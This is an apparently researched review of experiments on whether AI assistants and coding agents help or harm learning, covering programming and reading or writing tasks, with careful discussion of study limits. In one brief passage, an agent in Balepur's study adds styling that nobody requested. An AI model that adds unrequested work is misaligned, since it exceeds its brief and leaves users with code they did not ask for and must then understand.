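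These numbers measure the engineers' confidence, and Naboulsi didn't check whether they could do what they said. He had no control group, and the participants knew that he had designed the course. Confidence can be misleading, as it was for Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders. The pilot does show that an agent can take working adults through a full course, since all 27 completed it. But unlike Ines, they already knew how to program.

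Tran-Le and colleagues tested what people could do without help after using LeetCoach, an AI assistant instructed not to give complete solutions. Their 19 students, nine of whom they classed as novices, had about ten minutes for each of three short programming problems on the same topic and could use LeetCoach only on the second. The novices passed not many more tests with it than on the first problem, but on the third, which they worked on alone, they almost caught up with the advanced students. Tran-Le and colleagues call these gains substantial, but they were not statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance. Practice alone might also explain them, since people often do better on a third problem of the same type and the study had no group without the assistant. The third problem came minutes after the second, so nobody knows how much the novices retained.

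### Adults who chose their own subject

Stanford SCALE's *Research Study Repository*, a collection of research on AI in education, listed 172 randomised trials in December 2026. Few of the studies in this section resemble what Ines is doing. The students in Fischer and colleagues' study read alone, but the researchers chose the text and set the exam. The pupils in Taipei volunteered for their course, and many were motivated and had coded before, but the course determined what they would learn. Naboulsi's engineers were adult volunteers, but he measured only their confidence.

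Adults who choose their own subject are probably more motivated than the average student in Maryland, so they may be less likely to ignore the help. But they lack much of what made the Harvard tutor work. Kestin's team wrote the lessons, supplied the correct answers and monitored the students over Zoom. Ines has to find her own exercises, and her agent will solve them if she asks.

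## Do people learn to program when AI helps them write the code?

When Ines pastes in the code for her like button, she can study it or go straight on to the next feature. Experienced programmers face the same choice whenever a job requires a tool they have never used. In the best-known experiment, programmers who had an AI assistant learned less about such a tool than those who didn't. An earlier experiment with children learning to program found no loss in learning.

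### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people through a crowd-working platform and paid them $150 each. All had more than a year of Python experience, used Python at least weekly and had tried AI coding assistants. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior in its summary, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Shen did the work as an Anthropic fellow and Tamkin works for the company, which sells AI coding tools, so they had no commercial reason to look for harm.

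None of the participants had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. A library is ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs. An asynchronous program carries on with other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a database.

After a short warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that prints a message every second while other parts of the program run and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. As in a tutorial, the instructions included starter code and a short explanation of the ideas needed. Everyone could search the web. A randomly chosen half of the participants also had a chat assistant next to their code. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see their code, and would write the complete solution if asked. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible and that a quiz would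 follow.

Participants weren't allowed to use AI on the quiz, which had 14 questions worth 27 points. Some questions showed a faulty program and asked what was wrong with it. Others asked what a piece of code does, or how Trio works in general, such as what happens to a task when a task it started fails. No question required people to write code, because Shen and Tamkin didn't want to penalise syntax errors that anyone can fix with a quick search.

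Shen and Tamkin needed four pilot studies to get a fair comparison. In the first two, 35% and then about 25% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another platform and checked screen recordings. In the fourth pilot, people without AI lost time on ordinary Python syntax, so the main study gave everyone syntax hints.

### A gap of 17 points

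The group with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group that coded by hand averaged about 67%. The "17%" in most accounts of the study is the gap in percentage points. Relative to the other group's score, the AI group scored about a quarter lower. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which doesn't quite match the averages.

The gap is 0.738 standard deviations (SD). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who worked without AI outscored about 77% of the AI group. With only 26 people in each group, this estimate is rough, and by the usual formula the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. But the estimate hardly changed when Shen and Tamkin allowed for how fast people had finished the warm-up, and the group without AI did better at every level of experience.

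The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was small partly because some people spent a long time on their questions to the assistant, in a few cases up to 11 of the 35 minutes. *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* gives no weight to this result, on the grounds that the design can't answer questions about productivity. The fourth pilot supports that objection, since the AI group was clearly faster in that pilot, before Shen and Tamkin added the syntax hints. Other research has found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. The time saved in this exercise is therefore weak evidence of how much time AI saves in general. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with AI finished, but the group without AI still learned more.

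The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin didn't plan this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. They think the gap was largest on debugging because people without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one for people with AI, and had to fix them.

A common mistake with Trio shows how this could work. If programmers forget to put the keyword "await" in front of certain functions, the function never runs, and Python prints a warning that it was never awaited. To get rid of the warning, they have to find out what "await" does, which the quiz covered. Most people in the AI group had working code the first time they ran it, so they never saw such a warning. In the same way, Ines learned how her site stores information by tracing a report that had gone missing. The explanation is plausible,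 but Shen and Tamkin didn't vary the number of errors, so they can't separate its effect from the other differences between the groups.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and grouped the participants who had the assistant by what they asked it for and how much of the work they left to it. The six groups contain 24 people in total.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
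|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual questions | Asked only about ideas and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
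| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking the AI to check or fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33%. These averages aren't enough to conclude that Ines can use AI as much as she likes if she asks it to explain things. The two people in the top row do seem to support that conclusion, because they worked almost exactly like those who delegated, except that they asked follow-up questions.

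The table can't show that their questions were the reason. The assistant was assigned at random, so the 17-point gap between the two main groups is good evidence of cause and effect. But the people who had it chose how to use it. Someone who already understands asynchronous programming can ask a precise question about Trio, and would probably do well on the quiz without asking it. The people who kept asking for repairs may have done so because they were lost, and may have scored low because they were still lost at the end. The groups are also tiny, and Shen and Tamkin drew up the patterns after they had seen the recordings. According to Anthropic's summary, this part of the study establishes no causal link. To test for one, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using the assistant.

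Nine people pasted the AI's code into their program and nine typed it out by hand. Those who typed took about as long as the people without AI and scored no better than those who pasted, although Chi and Wylie's ranking implies they should have learned more. These people also chose their own method, but nothing here suggests that retyping is worth Ines's time.

The rules of the experiment may have encouraged people to delegate. Participants were paid the same however much they learned, and they were told to work quickly. One wrote afterwards that the time limit had changed the balance between understanding Trio and getting code that worked, compared with a normal day. Another admitted to getting "lazy" and reading the introduction to Trio less closely than usual. Ines has no time limit, but after a day at the pharmacy she may be in just as much of a hurry.

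### Does the gap last two days?

The quiz began right after the tasks, and the whole session took about an hour. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, testing people that soon made rereading look more effective than it was. If AI help worked the same way, an immediate quiz would understate the harm. Anthropic says the study doesn't settle whether the quiz predicts longer-term skill.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave first-year computer science students up to 30 minutes to complete three short programs in C. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 could use ChatGPT and 26 could use Google with its AI answers switched off. The ChatGPT group got 89% of the points for their programs, and the Google group got 69%. All the students then answered ten questions about the work without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google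 group 53%. When both groups answered the same questions 48 hours later, the scores were 39% and 52%.

So the gap stayed at about 0.7 to 0.8 SD. Shen and Tamkin found a gap of similar size, but the two quizzes measured different things. Bergh and Vassar mixed general programming questions with questions about the student's own solution. For one question, students had to give a line of code they had submitted. Right after the session, 85% of the Google group could do this accurately, against 48% of the ChatGPT group. Slamecka and Graf found a similar advantage for rhymes their students had produced themselves. Remembering a line of code doesn't show that a student could write the next program, and the students didn't have to write one.

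The Google group also spent about 24 minutes on the tasks and the ChatGPT group 16, so the difference may come from the extra time as much as from the kind of effort. Only about half of the ChatGPT group pasted in the instructions and accepted the answer. The rest wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar didn't compare the scores of these two subgroups.

Asking an AI for hints instead of solutions doesn't help much if the hints are bad. One student, who was left out of the analysis, asked ChatGPT for hints and questions, as a careful teacher might recommend. The conversation kept repeating itself, and time ran out before the student finished the second program.

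### Children who learned Python with a code generator

Unlike all these people, Ines is starting from nothing. The closest experiment on complete beginners is old for this field. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) taught basic Python to 69 children aged 10 to 17 who had never written code as text. The course had ten sessions of about 90 minutes over three weeks. It started with Scratch, where children build programs from coloured blocks, then moved on to 45 small Python tasks.

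Each task had two parts. In the first, the children wrote a program, and about half of them could type a description into a box and have Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, insert the code. In the second, they all changed a working program by hand, without Codex. The researchers marked each program as it came in and told the children what was wrong with it. The children then took two final tests without AI, one the day after the course and one a week later. The table gives the average scores.

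| | With Codex in the course | Without Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs in the course (Codex allowed) | 80% | 44% |
| Changing programs in the course (no AI) | 66% | 58% |
| Writing programs, the next day (no AI) | 61% | 63% |
| Changing programs, the next day (no AI) | 60% | 59% |
| Writing programs, a week later (no AI) | 59% | 50% |
| Changing programs, a week later (no AI) | 48% | 35% |

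Only the difference in the top row is too big to put down to chance. On the tests without AI, the two groups did about equally well the next day, and a week later the Codex group was ahead by an amount that could easily be due to chance. The children who had used Codex learned as much as the others even though they had relied on it heavily. When they used it, they handed in its code unchanged about half the time, and about a third of their requests were just the text of the task.

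The gain was larger among children who had done well on a Scratch test before the Python lessons. A week after the course, those who had used Codex scored 86% on writing programs, against 63% for those who hadn't. Among children who had done poorly on the Scratch test, Codex users scored 34% and the others 36%. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that the stronger children already understood ideas such as loops, so they could follow the generated code and learn from it how to express those ideas in Python. Each subgroup had only 16 to 18 children, and the researchers compared them on many measures, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

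Several differences could explain why Shen and Tamkin's programmers lost something and the children didn't. The children had three weeks, and a person read everything they handed in. Perhaps more important, they couldn't stop once the program worked, because the next task was to change a program like it by hand. This resembles the LISP lessons in which a similar problem followed each worked example. Kazemitabaar and colleagues note that the children may have learned from the changes they had to make. The comparison group also had more help than someone learning alone from a textbook. A child who couldn't write a program could skip it after a few minutes and see the correct solution, so both groups had finished examples to study.

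The course therefore can't show that having code written for you is harmless in general, because nobody took it without the exercises in changing code. In an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT, Ines doesn't have to change the code herself. If she wants a different like button, she can ask ChatGPT to change it.

### What ten studies add up to

Researchers have run many smaller studies in ordinary programming courses. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), for example, students in a beginners' C course alternated between working with and without ChatGPT on two assignments. They wrote better code in less time with it, but the gains in understanding were less consistent.

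Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, took a weighted average of the results of ten such studies, with 1,069 participants in total. The ten include the study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues. Each compared exam scores after a period of learning with or without AI. The meta-analysis reports effects in Hedges' g, the difference in SD with a small correction for studies with few participants.

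On average, students who had learned with AI scored 0.14 SD higher. The plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.47, so the true average could be a small loss or a fair-sized gain. Read on its own, this looks like a weak hint that AI helps a little. But in three of the studies the students with AI could also use it in the exam, and in the other seven they could not. Maier and colleagues calculated the effect separately for each kind:

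| Exam | Studies | Average effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI allowed | 3 | 0.76 SD | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| AI not allowed | 7 | −0.06 SD | −0.36 to 0.24 |

An exam with AI compares students who have an assistant with students who have none, so the 0.76 mostly reflects the assistant, like Peter's 18 out of 20. On the exams without AI, the difference was close to zero. The overall figure of 0.14 combines both kinds of exam, so allowing AI in more of the ten studies' exams would have raised it without anyone learning more.

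The separate figure for unaided exams is more useful to Ines, but it doesn't show that AI makes no difference. The range is wide enough to include a loss of a third of a standard deviation, which a teacher would care about. The average may also combine gains in some courses with losses in others, since the studies differed in how students used AI, and the type of exam explained less than half of the variation between results. Several studies didn't assign students at random. Maier and colleagues rated all three studies with AI in the exam, and three of the seven without it, as having a high or critical risk of bias.

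They also stopped searching in early December 2025, before Shen and Tamkin or Bergh and Vassar had published. A rough calculation that adds these two results to the pool of unaided tests and counts every estimate equally moves the average from −0.06 to roughly −0.2 SD, which is still inside the range Maier and colleagues give. This suggests that the average effect of AI help on what beginners and working programmers learn is between nothing and a modest loss, with a lot of variation around it.

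### Older models, and no agents

Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues used one from before ChatGPT was popular. Almost all the studies in the meta-analysis of learning also used OpenAI models from 2025 or earlier. Better models could change the results in either direction. They would give clearer and more accurate explanations to people who ask for them, but people who only want the code would see fewer errors and have less reason to look at how it works.

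The programmers in the Trio experiment also had to do more than Ines does with an agent. The recordings show people rereading the instructions and rewriting their questions before sending them, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that this helped them understand the task. With an agent, a single vague sentence can be enough, so they expect agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant did. This was a prediction, since nobody in their study used an agent. Other researchers have since tested coding agents directly in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026).

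## Do learners understand code that an agent wrote for them?

When a coding agent edits Ines's files, she only has to write requests and approve changes. Until recently, hardly anyone had tested whether people understand code they produced this way, or even code they wrote by hand. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that none of the 95 experiments in a review of how people understand programs tested participants on their own code. Programming teachers sometimes question students about their own programs, but most researchers seem to have assumed that people understand the code they have written.

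### Noughts and crosses with new rules

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Nishant Balepur and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. The board has 25 squares, each player places two symbols per turn, and the first to fill a row or column wins. The page had to show whose turn it was and announce the result. Students had up to 50 minutes and three starter files for the page's structure (HTML), appearance (CSS) and behaviour (JavaScript). They had been programming for more than five years on average, so they were far ahead of Ines.

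Half of the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files. It showed them each change, which they could accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code. It answered questions about syntax with snippets of a few lines, and refused to debug the game or write parts of it. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

This chatbot was much stricter than the ChatGPT that Ines would use, and using it was more like looking things up on a forum. Balepur and colleagues gave it to the comparison group instead of giving them no AI, partly because people told to work without AI often use it anyway, as Shen and Tamkin found in their pilots. The experiment therefore compares having an agent write the code with writing most of it yourself.

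Nobody told the students what would come after the game. First they answered 12 questions about their own code without seeing it, apart from the snippets quoted in some questions. Then they had 20 minutes to add three features: a win for taking all four corners, a colour for each player's symbols and a reset button. For this second task, everyone had the restricted chatbot but not the agent.

### Recognising your own code

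The students with the agent built a more complete game and finished sooner, but they did much worse on the questions, by more than 0.80 standard deviations. The gap varied a lot between the four types of question.

| Question | Agent | Chatbot | Gap in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
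| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece were different? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Students would get half of the questions in the second row right by guessing, so those with the agent could hardly tell their own code from an imitation. This is mostly a matter of memory. People remember what they have typed, as Bergh and Vassar's students did when they had to reproduce a line they had submitted. Ines could forget the exact wording of her code and still know how it works.

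The third row matters more to her. Students saw part of their own code, such as the function that draws the board, and chose the best of four descriptions of its purpose. Students who used the agent chose wrong more than a third of the time, although they had submitted that code shortly before.

The groups did equally well on the questions in the last row. One was about the line on the page that shows whose turn it is. The JavaScript finds that line by its name in the HTML, so if someone changed the name only in the HTML, the line would never update. Predicting such things is half of what Ines would need to understand her like button, and the agent did no measurable harm to this half. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that students who work with an agent learn how their website behaves without learning the code behind it.

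A language model wrote the questions from each student's code. Balepur and colleagues checked samples by hand and found few errors. Students with the chatbot had often finished less of the game, which might have made their questions easier. But comprehension depended very little on how complete the game was, so easier questions probably don't explain the gap.

### A better game that is harder to change

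The agent group scored about 4 points out of 100 higher on the second task, although students should find their code harder to extend if they understand it less well. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher.

Balepur and colleagues explain this with a statistical model that divides the 4-point difference into parts. In the model, the agent group gained about 18 points by starting from a better game, lost about 20 by understanding it less well, and gained another 6 or 7 that neither factor explains.

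Suppose two students are adding the reset button. One has a complete game from the agent but has to search for where the program stores the board. The other knows where that is because she wrote the code, but her game can't detect a win yet, so she has to finish the old task before she can do all of the new one.

Some of the advantage of a better start came from the marking, because six of the 12 marks depended on features from the first task. A student whose game couldn't place symbols, for example, automatically lost the three marks for colouring them. The 20-point loss is less certain than the gap on the questions. The tool was assigned at random but understanding was not, so students who understood their code may have extended it better because they were better programmers. The statistical model adjusts for this only through a short web programming quiz that everyone took at the start.

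For Ines, the result means that the head start from an agent's code can roughly make up for her weaker understanding of it, at least for one small change on the same evening. Nobody tested a second or third change. The head start might shrink with each one while the disadvantage of not knowing the code remains, or she might gradually learn the code by changing it.

### Can she read the changes instead of writing them?

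Agents let learners review each change before accepting it, which is one way to keep up with the code. Balepur and colleagues looked at what the 27 students with the agent typed and how they accepted its edits. Many students did several of the things listed in the table, so they appear in more than one row.

| What students did | Students | Comprehension score | Quiz beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
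| **Prompting** | | | |
| Asked the agent to explain the code | 6 | 64% | 69% |
| Copied the written requirements | 25 | 65% | 67% |
| Reported a fault and asked for a fix | 5 | 69% | 66% |
| Put the requirements into programming terms | 9 | 74% | 68% |
| **Reviewing** | | | |
| Sent the next prompt, which accepted the edits | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Changed edits by hand or rejected them | 15 | 66% | 68% |
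| Accepted all edits with one click | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 78% | 71% |

Among students who used an agent, those who approved each file separately did best, but they still scored below the chatbot group, which averaged roughly 84% over the four types of question. Balepur and colleagues infer that current ways of reviewing may never replace writing code, but seven students are too few to support that. Those seven also chose to review this way, and they had scored highest on the quiz beforehand. The ranking stayed the same after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for quiz scores, but approving a file doesn't show that a student read it.

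Hardly any of the students had a reason to read closely. They could see in the preview whether the game worked, and only 16% of all the participants expected to have to change it later. By contrast, Shen and Tamkin had warned their participants about a quiz. The game experiment is good evidence about what people understand when they use an agent to get a job done, but much weaker evidence about someone like Ines, who might read the changes to learn from them. To find out how much such readers learn, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to read and explain every change.

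The first row of the table is surprising. The six students who asked for explanations scored about as low as those who copied the requirements, whereas in the Trio experiment, the two people who had the AI write code and then asked about it did best of all. The six students sent only about seven such prompts between them. The example Balepur and colleagues give is a request to explain the whole project first, which may have come before there was much of a game to explain.

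Students who put the requirements into programming terms told the agent, for example, which element should hold the message and where it belonged. They had to think about the structure of the page before the agent wrote anything. But they may have been able to phrase requests that way because they already understood the code, so the habit may be a sign of understanding rather than its cause.

The amount of code also matters. The agent group's JavaScript files averaged 125 lines and the chatbot group's 83, partly because the agent group's games were more complete. Within the agent group, students with shorter files and fewer comments understood their code better. One student's agent added styling that nobody had asked for and the task didn't require, which gave the student more code to read.

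### What a programmer brings to an agent

Students who did well on the quiz built better games with the chatbot but not with the agent, because nearly everyone who used the agent built a good game. A teacher could not have identified the skilled programmers from the agent group's games alone. In both groups, students who knew more beforehand understood their code better afterwards.

Skill made more difference to the result in another experiment, where students couldn't see the code the agent wrote. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, studied "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to an AI system and trying out the result, without looking at the code. They gave 100 students in Zurich three tasks, such as rebuilding a small sample application.

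Students who did better on a computer science test also built better applications, with a correlation of 0.39 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Students who wrote better essays also built better applications, with a correlation of 0.29. When Thorgeirsson and colleagues controlled for general reasoning ability, the correlation with computer science fell to 0.28 but was still clear, while the correlation with writing fell to 0.19 and could have been due to chance. Surprisingly, students who said they used AI more often did slightly worse.

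Knowledge of programming helps even people who can't see the program, probably because it helps them notice what needs describing and guess why something went wrong. The two experiments differ in what students had to work out for themselves. Balepur and colleagues supplied a written list of requirements, and 25 of the 27 students with the agent simply copied from it. In Zurich, students had to try out an application and describe it themselves, and they scored only 45% on average.

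The test scores and essay grades together accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in performance. All the students had taken an introductory computer science course, so none were complete beginners like Ines. The result is also a correlation, so it doesn't show that she would direct agents better after a programming course. It does fit Anthropic's usage data, in which novices reach a verified success less often than people with more experience.

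### Less effort, and glad of it

Balepur's students noticed that they understood less, and their ratings of their own understanding matched their scores fairly well. They still preferred the agent to the chatbot. Students who had just used the chatbot rated their understanding of their code at 4.2 out of 5 on average, but when asked what they would want for a new task, they rated the agent 3.9, the chatbot 2.7, and the option of switching between the two 4.1.

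One student who used the agent wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." Another rarely looked at the agent's changes, though they expected this to be "detrimental in the long run". A third could see that the chatbot was good for learning but asked what the point of learning was if the AI could build everything.

An earlier study, *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), found a similar trade-off. Twenty students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions, did one set of tasks with Copilot and another with an agent. The tasks were to fix or extend existing programs, or write new ones to analyse data from the web. The students solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Successful solutions took 25.1 minutes of the student's own time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent, or about 28 minutes including the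 agent's working time.

Some of the work the agent took over would have taught students nothing. With Copilot, they spent a good deal of time getting the right versions of Python and other components to run, about eight minutes in one case, while the agent did this by itself. But students using the agent also lost track of the code. Some asked it which folder its changes were in, and one had not expected ten files of more than 1,000 lines each. Just over half said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, but that difference could be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues didn't test their understanding. One student said of Copilot that "it's the bad code and errors that helps me understand" the changes. That matches Shen and Tamkin's explanation of why people who worked without AI learned more.

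The same shift appeared in Appelt and Glauben (2026), *From Assistants to Agents*, in which 24 developers had to find their way around an unfamiliar program. They took 61.7% less time with Copilot's agent than with its question-and-answer mode and reported a much lower workload, but their code was not significantly more correct. They also moved from working with the tool to watching it. Developers normally do such a task to get to know the program, so the time saved may not be a gain.

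### GPT-4.1 and fifty minutes

Balepur's agent ran on a model from April 2025, and the agents in Chen's and Thorgeirsson's experiments used models of about the same age. A stronger model would probably build the whole game from one copied list, so students would have even less reason to look at the code. It would also give them a better starting point for the second task. It is unclear whether the two effects would still cancel out.

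The size of the task matters at least as much. A student can read 125 lines of JavaScript in a few minutes. But some people now give agents jobs that would take an experienced person a full working day, and reading all the output from one could take Ines longer than she has in an evening. Newer agents can propose a plan before they write anything, but Balepur and colleagues haven't tested whether discussing the plan helps people understand the result better.

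They also tested understanding of one particular program, which they distinguish from learning a skill that carries over to others. Their web programming quiz drew on 24 questions, two per topic. Each student answered one per topic, so that a later study could use the other to measure learning. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the students with the agent would have been worse at building their next website by hand.

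### Knowledge debt

Software developers take on "technical debt" when they use a shortcut that makes a program harder to change later. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to developers' understanding. A developer takes on "knowledge debt" whenever an agent changes the code in a way she doesn't fully understand. Other researchers have called much the same thing epistemic debt or comprehension debt.

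Mehra and colleagues at the consulting firm Accenture argue that developers who rely on agents miss out on incidental learning. Developers used to search for an error, read several explanations, compare possible fixes and write one they could justify. Along the way they picked up things they hadn't been looking for, such as how a library works or why others avoid a certain design. A developer who pastes the error into an agent gets a fix in seconds and learns none of this. Mehra and colleagues say the gaps add up unnoticed because the work keeps getting done. They become apparent only when the developer has to manage without the agent, and by then catching up is hard.

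If the agent builds the login for Ines's site and she accepts the code without reading it, she doesn't know how her login works, and she has also missed a chance to learn how logins work in general. She could fill the first gap by reading the code when she needs to, and she wouldn't need to if she abandoned the site. She would carry the second gap into every later project.

Balepur's experiment is reasonable evidence for the first debt, since students couldn't say what parts of their own code were for. The best evidence for the second is the gap on Shen and Tamkin's quiz. Mehra and colleagues cite it but overstate it slightly when they write that people who delegated everything showed the steepest decline in skill. The lowest scores came from people who kept asking the AI to fix their code, and Shen and Tamkin didn't measure a decline, because all the participants were new to the library.

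They also rely on comparisons with older tools, such as satellite navigation, which researchers have linked to poorer spatial memory. But those comparisons involve people who stop using an ability they already have, whereas Ines would not acquire the ability in the first place.

No study has shown that the debt accumulates. To find out, researchers would have to follow people through many projects and see whether the gap widens. It might not, because people also learn from work they didn't do. The customer support workers who were faster when their AI system failed may be an example. Mehra and colleagues have built a prototype that watches a coding agent and offers its user short lessons, but they haven't yet tested it on users or found a way to measure the debt.

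Park and colleagues studied Reddit discussions and found that experienced developers have to work to understand what an agent is doing at several stages of a job. One way they cope is to have other agents do part of the supervision. This may catch errors, but it gives the developer even less reason to read the code.

The code may be easier to maintain than the word "debt" suggests. Staron's *Ai improves productivity in the short term, without decreasing maintainability* summarises an experiment with about 150 developers in which AI help sped up the work without making the code harder to maintain. If that also holds for agents, Ines would still have to learn her own site as somebody else's program, but that might be about as easy as learning one that a person had written by hand.

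## What is lost, or gained, when AI does the reading and writing?

For her second project, understanding how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, Ines has to find sources, read them and write up what she learns. None of this involves code, and an AI system can now do all of it for her.

### What searching and drafting do for a learner

Suppose Ines wants to know whether resistance falls when a hospital prescribes less of an antibiotic. Her first searches go badly because she doesn't know the terms researchers use, but she picks some up from the titles she finds. Then she reads one study in which resistance fell within a year and another in which it didn't. To find out why, she has to compare their methods, and she notices that the second hospital kept admitting patients from nursing homes that prescribed as much as ever. When she starts a half-page summary for her colleagues, she gets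 stuck mid-sentence because she can't explain why the nursing homes matter, so she rereads that part.

Researchers in a small field called "search as learning" study this process. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the field's models, in which people start out uncertain, explore a topic, form a focus, collect material and then present what they found. Learners often go back a step when a search fails or they can't finish a sentence.

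Comparing the two studies makes Ines decide which differences matter, much as shuffled exercises in the older psychology research make students choose a formula. Drafting is close to self-explanation. But she also wastes effort, for instance on pages she can't open or on reading what a bacterium is for the fifth time. An AI summary spares her both the useful effort and the wasted effort.

### Advice for a friend

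*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, October 2025) compared learning from AI summaries with learning from web links in seven experiments with 10,462 people. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, read about it using either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote the friend some advice (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*).

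The people with ChatGPT spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more similar to other people's. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that 1,501 readers who didn't know how the writers had done their research found the advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

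To test whether ChatGPT had shown people less than Google did, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as one summary in the style of ChatGPT. Each person could type only one query. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but some got the usual links and others got AI Overview, Google's own AI summary. The people who read summaries still wrote thinner advice.

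Adding sources to the summary didn't help either. In an experiment with about 800 people and a version of ChatGPT that supplied live web links, only about one in four clicked on any link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. Melumad, in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, concludes that people who have received a summary aren't motivated to dig into the original sources. Ines should keep that in mind when she gets a research report with forty citations.

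These large experiments have consistent results, but they measure learning indirectly. Melumad and Yun looked at what people wrote and how much they thought they had learned, and someone can know a lot about a subject and still write a friend only a few lines about it. New Mexico State University's *NMSU researcher co-leads national study showing AI prompts passive learning* (2025) makes the stronger claim that people with AI summaries "retained less", though the paper's abstract mentions no memory test.

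The participants also had little reason to make an effort, since their pay didn't depend on the quality of the advice. Melumad and Yun partly addressed this by repeating the comparison with topics that mattered to people personally, and the difference remained. People with AI stopped sooner, though, so the results don't show whether people learn less from ten minutes with a summary than from ten minutes with links.

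Smaller studies of students have had mixed results. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, found that students who gathered information with a language model made less mental effort than students who used a search engine, but their work had less depth. Divekar and colleagues gave 20 students up to ten minutes to learn how the internet or the power grid works, once with ChatGPT and once with Google, and then had them write an essay from their notes. The students wrote longer and more precise requests with ChatGPT, which showed that they knew what information they lacked, but two outside experts graded both sets of essays about equally. With only 20 students, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

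### Thirty-five minutes with or without ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, measured learning more directly. In spring 2025 they brought 211 Middlebury College undergraduates into computer rooms and gave each an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR). The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone got an introductory text of about 1,300 words and could search the web. Students in randomly chosen rooms could also use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, which was already open on their computers.

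Everyone then answered five questions without help. About a week later the students came back and unexpectedly had to answer ten more questions and write a second essay on the same topic, all without AI. Correct answers and good essays earned tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes, so the students had a reason to learn as well as to finish.

About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. The table compares everyone who was allowed to use it with everyone who wasn't.

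| | AI forbidden | AI allowed | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test right after the session | 56.3% | 63.5% | 0.28 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 53.9% | 0.21 |
| First essay, written with AI or without (out of 10) | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.34 |
| Second essay, written a week later without AI | 4.5 | 4.8 | 0.24 |

AI access added roughly one correct answer for every three students on each test. For comparison, the whole session raised the scores of students without AI by about 1 SD, and AI added another quarter of that. The results a week later are less certain than the immediate ones, because chance alone would produce a gap of that size about 7% of the time if AI made no difference. In an earlier version of the paper, from July 2026, Contractor and Reyes reported a gain of 0.27 SD on both tests and described more of it as lasting than they did in October.

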